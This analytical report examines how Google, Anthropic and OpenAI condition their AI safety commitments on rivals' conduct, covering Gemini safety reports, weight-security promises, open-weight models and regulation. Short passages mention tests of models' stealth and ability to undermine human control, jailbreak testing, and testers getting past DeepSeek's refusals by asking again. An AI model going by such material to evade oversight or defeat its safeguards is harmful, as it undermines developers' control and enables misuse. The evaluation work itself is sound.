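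OpenAI has moved closer to the collective argument that Google made in February 2025. It has called for frontier laboratories to act together, with help from governments, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company proposed common thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. It argued that a laboratory holding back alone could lose ground to its competitors. Even so, OpenAI had by then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own, and said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

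### How Anthropic treats its rivals' conduct

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved in the same direction as OpenAI's rules, though in a different way. When OpenAI published its clause, Anthropic's policy opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider explained that the policy had always included a warning that the company might remove key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

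The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's February 2026 rewrite abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

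OpenAI's clause lets it do less if a rival is careless. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic also makes promises that depend on what rivals do, but they mostly work the other way, committing it to do more in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
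| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

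The first promise applies when a company is in the lead, a case Google's framework leaves open. Anthropic accepts that it should then slow down if it has to. The second promise is close to the conditional cooperation that game theorists recommend, because rivals can get Anthropic to hold back by being careful and proving it.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the most difficult situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have no significant lead, and its competitors would not all have strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but does not commit to one. It also admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in.

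These promises have become more relevant since the summer. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which a model can do by doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The first two promises also cover forthcoming models, so Anthropic may already need to consider how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are.

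Google stresses that strong security at one company is worth more when others have it too. Anthropic, by contrast, suggests that companies could need less protection against each other if credible common rules bound them all, because they would no longer have to treat one another as possible thieves. The level of security Anthropic recommends for the most capable models therefore depends partly on who remains outside such rules.

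Anthropic can still use a rival's conduct to justify going ahead with a risky model, but it must do so publicly. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on the argument that its own models add little to that risk, it must discuss this in its next Risk Report, a public assessment it issues every three to six months. It must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It may redact sensitive details.

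When such a comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Google requires neither this extra approval nor publication of the comparison. But unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to remain more protective than the rival it cites, so its board and trust could approve a model with weaker safeguards than a competitor's if they found the argument convincing.

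## Whether Google has relied on rivals' conduct in its releases

Google published its safety assessment of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, two months after adding the comparison criteria to the framework. Google did not appeal to other companies' models or security, and did not need to, because the criteria apply only to a model that has reached one of the framework's capability levels. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none.

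### Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers five areas. In each, Google compared the model with something other than a competitor's product.

| Area | Main result | What Google compared the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Accurate answers, but generally too little new or complete detail to help much | What people can find on the internet |
| Cyber attacks | Solved 11 of 12 older hard challenges and none of 13 newer ones | Tasks suited to experienced professionals |
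| Manipulation | More persuasive than printed arguments on most measures, but no clear change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flashcards and an earlier Gemini model |
| AI research | Well below the alert threshold | Solutions written by people, and earlier Gemini models |
| Undermining human control | Passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | Fixed tests, and earlier Gemini models |

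Gemini 3 Pro came closest to a critical level in cyber attacks. The older challenges tested single skills, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models, and so stayed above the alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to cross. The newer challenges were complete attacks, which could require the model to break into a network, map it and then break into a second machine. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, so Google placed it below the critical level.

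The scoring was lenient. Google counted an older challenge as solved if any one of 75 attempts succeeded, so a challenge that Gemini solved only 1% of the time would still have had about an even chance of counting.

To judge how much harm such skills could do, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage had cost the attackers, and Google considered how far AI could reduce that cost. The size of the reduction depends on the baseline. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without AI, $600,000 with a rival's model and $550,000 with Gemini. Gemini saves the attacker $450,000 compared with using no AI, but only $50,000 compared with using the rival's model. Google's baseline was the cost of real attacks, which does not account for anything competitors have released.

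Google's standard for weapons changed between models. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold for weapons. Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but further analysis showed that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting, yet Google reported that it had not reached even the alert threshold. Google said this was because version 3.0 of the framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. It did not justify the change by what rivals were doing, and it kept its weapons safeguards in place, though a sceptic could fairly say that it had changed the threshold to suit the model.

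Google assessed Deep Think before version 3.0 of its framework, when the framework still included a warning that Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on others. Google says that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and applies matching safeguards. It mentions no exception for cases where the rest of the industry is careless. It does not explain which safeguards Deep Think had while Google was unsure whether the model had reached a critical level.

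Google released Gemini 3 Pro with filters on dangerous requests and training to refuse them, and had internal and outside teams continually try to break these defences. The model was meant to withhold concrete help with an attack but give information that was generic or easy to find in a textbook. For cyber attacks, Google had a reason to add safeguards under its framework, which requires a response plan for a model that crosses an alert threshold. For weapons, the model had crossed no threshold, and Google described its safeguards as a precaution. This is some evidence that Google will add safeguards before its rules require them, although filters of this kind cost far less than the strictest security levels.

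Google did not claim a numbered security level for the model. It listed measures such as access controls, physical security and rewards for reporting flaws, and said that it matched its security to the risk. The framework recommends a numbered level only for models at a critical level, so Google did not break its own rules by omitting one. But readers cannot tell from the list whether the weights had level 2 protection or something stronger, so they cannot compare Google's security with other companies'.

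Google accepted the risk only because Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level. Almost none of its reasoning depended on other companies' AI models. The probable exception is its use of a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded the trial, so participants may have used competitors' models too. Google treated the preliminary results as a sign of how much such models help novices in practice, and did not use them to argue that a rival already offered the same help.

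Google approved the launch through "internal decision making processes" that it did not describe, and someone involved may have had competitors in mind. Under the framework, a model that has reached no capability level is acceptable without further argument, so a private comparison with rivals could not have made this release easier to approve. For the same reason, the absence of a comparison is weak evidence of how Google would treat a model that had reached a critical level and was expensive to protect.

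### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google disclosed less about Gemini 3.1 Pro than about Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind directs readers to its safety reports for full results and to its model cards for summaries. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for much of the background, including Google's approach to evaluation. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the launch, says Google ran the framework's tests but published only a quick summary of them.

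ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reproduces Google's four-sentence passage on cyber attacks. Google reported that the model had crossed the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level. It did not name the safeguards there, give a security level or mention another company.

The ground for acceptance was therefore the same as before, but outsiders are less able to check it. They could see that Gemini 3 Pro had failed all 13 of the harder challenges. If its successor had solved four of them, Google might still have placed it below the critical level, and a reader of those four sentences would not know how close it had come. This matters for the dispute about rivals because the comparison criteria become relevant as soon as a model reaches that level.

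### The safety report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. Much of the difference comes from Google's more thorough examination of its safeguards. The earlier report covered them in about two pages, while the newer one has a chapter on safeguards and a separate eight-page section of misuse tests. Those tests, which cover cyber attacks and chemical and biological harm, examine how well the safeguards handle dangerous requests and withstand jailbreaks.

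This suggests a change in the kind of argument Google needed to make. If a model is too weak to help an attacker much, it matters little whether its filters work, but once it can help, the company has to show that they do. Still, Google also put safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so extensive testing does not prove that Argon had reached a critical level. The report's headings show that Google assessed Argon against the critical levels for weapons and cyber attacks and the lower tracked level for weapons, but they do not give the results.

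Those verdicts determine whether rivals' conduct could have affected the decision. If Argon had reached none of the levels, Google could have accepted the risk as it did with Gemini 3 Pro. If Argon had reached the critical level for cyber attacks, Google could have used the matching test to accept security below level 2+. A statement that Argon's weights had level 2+ protection would show that Google did not need the test.

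The headings are more informative about AI research. One reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next says that parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Argon had therefore probably not reached even the lower of the two critical levels in this area. If so, Google did not yet have to decide whether to adopt security level 3 or 4, and the release did not test the collective-action argument for AI research, where it is strongest.

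Google's other publications on Argon contain no obvious appeal to rivals. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an article from the automated fact-checking site The Stochastic Parrot, describes a search for nine names connected with rival companies and their models. The search found none of them in the text of Argon's model card, Google's posts of 30 September and 13 October, or a post on robotics.

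This is weak evidence, even if the search was accurate. The search did not include the safety report, where Google would be most likely to explain why it accepted a risk. A search for names would also miss the phrase "other publicly available models", which the framework uses to refer to competitors. Google used a similar phrase in the post of 13 October, when it claimed that Argon outperformed "other frontier models". Even a complete search could not rule out that Google relied on a comparison, because Google doesn't have to announce that it has done so.

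A table of test results, included as an image, did name three rival models. By The Stochastic Parrot's count, Argon had the highest score on 13 of 19 rows, tied on one and trailed on five. It also came first on an outside ranking, the Vals Index, with 68.90 points, against 67.04 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Google published these results to promote the model, but they also bear on the comparison criteria. To argue that Argon added little risk because of a rival's weak safeguards, Google would need a public model of similar ability, and a larger lead for Argon would make the argument harder. A lead of under two points does little to weaken it, and general tests of coding or office work are a poor guide to how well a model can attack a hospital network. Even so, Google could not easily tell its own reviewers that Argon was nothing new while promoting it to customers as the best model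 available.

### Defenders first

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Google said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the first users of Gemini 4 Argon were selected cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait, and that only the defenders would get a version without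 the usual restrictions on cyber work.

Removing the restrictions for this group makes sense because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A security team that suspects a flaw in a hospital's records system may want a working attack to prove the flaw exists. A filter strict enough to keep that attack from a criminal would also keep it from the team. With the Fairwind Program, Google checked who was asking instead of what they asked for.

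The second stage came about two weeks later, on 13 October, when Google published another launch post. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, described Google's approach to the model's safety and security. If general access began that day, defenders had a 13-day head start. That is enough time to find serious flaws, but not much time to write patches and persuade every hospital to install them.

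Google DeepMind treats small private releases as less risky than public ones, so it could justify the first stage by the small number of people with access, whatever its competitors were doing. That justification no longer applied once access widened. Google then had to rely on Argon's limited abilities, its safeguards or a comparison with other public models. If rivals' conduct influenced the release of Argon, it most likely did so at this second stage. The news reports of 30 September and 1 October are not evidence about that stage.

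The delay was a commercial disadvantage, because Google withheld the product it considered its most powerful from most of its paying customers in a market where competitors release new models every few weeks. But the delay lasted only 13 days, and the scheme also had commercial benefits. Google was selling Argon partly as a tool for cyber defence, so having security experts use it to find real flaws was good publicity.

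The delay also fits poorly with the strictest reading of the industry clause. If a rival had already offered the public an equally capable model with weak filters, criminals could have used that model during the 13 days, and Google's restraint would have achieved little beyond giving defenders a useful tool. Holding Argon back suggests Google thought either that no equally dangerous model was freely available or that a precaution could be worthwhile even if others did not take it. But restricting access is a deployment mitigation, so the delay is not evidence that Google would adopt expensive security for its weights if its rivals did not.

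OpenAI had already accepted disadvantages because of a model's cyber abilities when it tightened its safeguards on Astra in August. Google and five other companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, the day before Argon's announcement. Google therefore had some reason to expect that its main competitors would be careful too.

This order of events does not show that Google was waiting for them. OpenAI's measures in August mainly concerned how its own staff used and protected Astra, while Google's concerned which customers could use Argon and when. Google also needed time to select and vet the defenders, so it must have planned the restricted launch before the signing ceremony, although it may have known by then what the accord would contain. It did not publicly make the restrictions conditional on what others did. A harder test would arise if a competitor released an equally capable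 model to everyone while Google was still restricting Argon. Google would then have to choose between keeping the restriction and using the rival's release as a reason to end it.

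## Whether other developers have adopted similar protection

In the industry clause, Google DeepMind says the value of some safeguards depends on whether "all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Outsiders can partly check this for security mitigations, because most large developers have published a description of how they protect their model weights.

### What other companies promise about theft

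METR compared AI developers' published safety policies in December 2025. Twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, and METR counted twelve published policies. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and the one from the South Korean company Naver did not.

Several large developers don't name the attackers they mean to keep out, which makes their promises harder to compare with Google's security levels.

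| Company | What it promises for its more dangerous models | Nearest Google level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | To keep out most attackers, including organised criminals, corporate spies, its own employees and untargeted state hacking | About 2+ |
| Microsoft | To keep out most cybercrime groups and insiders, with stronger but unsettled measures for the most dangerous models | About 2+, with an undefined higher tier |
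| xAI | To keep out a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | Between 2 and 2+ |
| G42 | To keep out criminals and terrorists at its own level 2, and thieves with state support at levels 3 and 4 | Same numbers, stricter wording at level 2 |
| OpenAI | Six kinds of security practice, including access management and auditing | Unclear |
| Amazon | Measures against unauthorised access to weights | Unclear |
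| Meta | Access for a few experts only, with protection as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Unclear |

For misuse risks, other developers' security targets are closer to Google's than its warning in version 2.0 might suggest. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI were all aiming to stop roughly the same attackers that Google now associates with level 2+. When METR made its comparison, Google was behind some of them on paper, because it still recommended level 2 for these risks while Anthropic and Microsoft already named insiders and criminal groups. Google moved to level 2+ four months later, though its actual security may have been higher all along.

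Other developers' commitments match Google's recommendations much less closely for AI research, where Google recommends security levels 3 and 4. Five other companies in METR's comparison (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a small developer of coding models) treated automated AI research as a separate danger. METR quotes none of them as promising to protect a model with this capability from a determined state from the start. Magic came closest, promising to make theft extremely difficult for criminals and "eventually" for states. Microsoft admitted that security practices needed more work before they could protect models at its highest risk level. G42 promised to resist thieves with state support, but its thresholds cover only biology and cyber attacks.

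No developer had clearly committed to level 4 by the end of 2025, including Google, which recommends that level but has not promised to meet it. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and OpenAI has tightened protection of its most capable models, but METR has not published a newer comparison.

Companies with equally strong promises may also have to act on them at different times, because they measure risk against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021, while Google compares it to a world without generative AI. Amazon asks whether the model adds anything to "other publicly available research or tools". If those include public AI models, Amazon's threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a better one. The same model could therefore need extra security at OpenAI but not at Amazon.

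METR's comparison can show that the promises differ, but not which data centre a thief would find easiest to enter.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has agreed

The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place for Google and its rivals to work out common standards. Its February 2026 technical report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, is based on discussions among experts from member companies and shows how much progress they had made on cyber risks.

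Every Forum member had published a framework that treats advanced cyber attacks as a key risk. The Forum described an "emerging industry consensus" that a model needs further attention if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every company also treated the discovery of previously unknown software flaws as a major warning sign.

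The agreement is useful progress, since "similar protection" means little if companies apply it to different models. But its terms are loose. Google's cyber threshold doesn't mention beginners or automation, while Meta's thresholds describe specific outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network. Two members could test the same model and reasonably disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

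The Forum conceded that developers still have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help, and that this may make it hard to compare safety standards between companies. For example, a model might cut the time a beginner needs to break into a hospital's network from a year to a month. One company could call that significant while another might not use the word until the job took only a weekend, and both would be applying the consensus threshold. The Forum suggested that members might later agree on a definition.

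It also left open whether to worry more about many novices who each do a little more damage or about one attacker who does a great deal. That choice affects how members would treat a model that adds only a little to the risk from existing ones. Such a model looks harmless to a company watching for a single catastrophic attack, but much less so if the company is counting total victims.

### Models that anyone can download

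A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up security against theft and most other protection. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such a developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often easily undo the model's refusal training. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

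These models are only months behind closed models such as Gemini, so Google has reason to count them when judging whether the industry is well protected. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, the Anthropic model was 93 days old. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, had earlier found an average gap of four months since January.

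The gap in cyber abilities seems to be somewhat longer. In October, Barry reported Epoch AI's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed that score between those of two OpenAI models from March and April, 157 and 162, while the best closed models had reached 171. They warned that some scores came from only a few tests. The estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

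AISI tested models itself in July and found a shorter gap. The tests included 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to fully compromise. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the networks. That is a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence about the gap between models than about how a real hospital would fare against an attack.

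METR's list of companies with a safety policy included Amazon but not Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Amazon's policy requires special security only after a model crosses a critical threshold, so Amazon could publish Ergo's weights without breaking its own rules if it judged the model to be below that threshold. Even if every developer had a policy, the industry could therefore still produce open-weight models, and each new one would put a higher level of ability beyond anyone's control.

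### What a few months are worth

These gaps support Google's claim that one company's security has limited benefit. If an open-weight model will match Gemini in six months, a thief who steals Gemini's weights on the first day gets that capability six months early, while one who steals them in the last week gains almost nothing. If a theft is equally likely at any time in that period, it brings the danger forward by three months on average. Perfect security at Google would prevent only that head start, because after six months the thief could download an equally capable model.

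But a few months can matter a lot. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. Each new model starts another period of protection, so as long as Google stays ahead of open-weight developers, good security keeps its latest few months of progress away from thieves.

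The length of the gap also depends partly on security. If somebody stole the best closed model and posted it online, the gap would fall to zero that day. Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights, by collecting large amounts of its written reasoning and training their own model on it. In the policy that METR quotes, xAI promises to guard against this method, which it says is highly effective and takes far less computing power than building the original. Companies that prevent theft and copying therefore help preserve the gap that makes their own precautions worthwhile.

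If "all relevant organisations" in Google's industry clause means every developer with a powerful model, a single open-weight release is enough to prevent the condition from being met, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Google could keep citing the lack of similar protection however careful OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers became. Because those developers could not satisfy the condition, it would give them no reason to adopt similar protection.

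The narrower reading avoids this by treating an organisation as relevant only once its own model reaches the critical capability level. Open-weight developers would then become relevant several months after the leaders, and until then the leaders could meet the condition without them. Google would also have a reason to protect its newest models most strictly and to review the protection of older ones.

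Google's comparison criteria let it lower its recommended security when similar public models have weaker protection. An open-weight model is the clearest example. Argon may be close to qualifying for such a reduction. Mantell and Stewart reported that Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, and Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was on a par with the same Anthropic model on a different index. Kimi's weights became public 22 days after Argon's general release.

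That comparison combines two different indices of general ability, so it is weak evidence about weapons or cyber attacks. There is no public sign that Google has used it. But if Argon had reached a critical level, by late autumn Google could have made a respectable case for guarding it less strictly, even if rivals with closed models protected theirs well.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported in October that Moonshot had removed material related to cyber attacks from the model's training. This safeguard would be harder for people who download the model to remove than a refusal, because the model has learned less about hacking, whoever runs it. Someone could probably teach it the missing material, but that would take data, skill and a good deal of computing power.

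The cuts had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about 10 percentage points of a 57-point improvement.

AISI's later tests also suggest that a lot of ability remained. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same since July, while the models that anyone could download had become more capable.

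Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do, and its figures fit that aim. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Kimi would have beaten that score without the safeguard, but the released version did not. Moonshot was reasoning about marginal risk, much as Google's comparison criteria do, but used it as a reason to add a safeguard. A familiar weakness of this reasoning is that the limit rises as rivals release more capable models. If DeepSeek's next model solves 95%, Moonshot can release one that solves 94% and still say it has not pushed the limits.

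Cuts of this kind offer open-weight developers a way around a security condition they cannot meet. The industry clause concerns models that reach critical capabilities. If a developer removed enough of a dangerous ability, the clause would not cover its model, and Google could not fairly complain that the weights were unprotected. Moonshot would probably have to remove much more of its model's ability to help with cyber attacks to reach that point.

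The approach looks very unlikely to work for AI research. The skills that would let a model speed up AI development are largely the programming skills that customers want, so companies are unlikely to remove them on purpose. Moonshot, for example, advertised Kimi's score on a test of coding agents, where Kimi came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Open-weight developers therefore have the least to offer as a substitute for Level 4, the protection that Google says the whole field must adopt.

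### What the law asks of every large developer

A government could require the same level of protection from every developer, but California has not. Under SB 53, in the text that METR quotes, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to a list of subjects, including how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. A company could satisfy that requirement by describing either level 2 or level 4. Because the provision covers only unreleased weights, a developer that plans to publish its model has to protect it only until release.

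The European Union's code of practice requires more of the companies that sign it. They commit to an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" throughout a model's life, enough to make the risk from theft acceptable. But each company defines its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, but two companies can still define them differently and end up with different levels of security.

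One requirement in the code could raise standards over time. Signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going "beyond best practice", according to the quotation in METR's template. A company that took this definition seriously would have to improve whenever its best rival did. Google's matching test instead lets a leader fall back to a rival's level. A European regulator might object to a framework that relied heavily on the test, though the definition is general enough for Google to argue that its framework as a whole is ahead of the field.

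Neither text does much about open weights after release. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it did not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Because developers must comply with their own frameworks, the exact wording of those frameworks matters more. If Google had promised level 4 security for every model that automates AI research, California could enforce that promise. Google instead recommends level 4 and allows itself to "otherwise assess" that weaker security is adequate. To show a breach, a regulator would probably have to prove that Google had not made such an assessment, or had made it in bad faith, which is far harder than proving that the weights had only level 3 protection. Every other large developer has the same incentive to write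 its promises loosely, because precise promises now expose it to a legal risk that vaguer competitors avoid.
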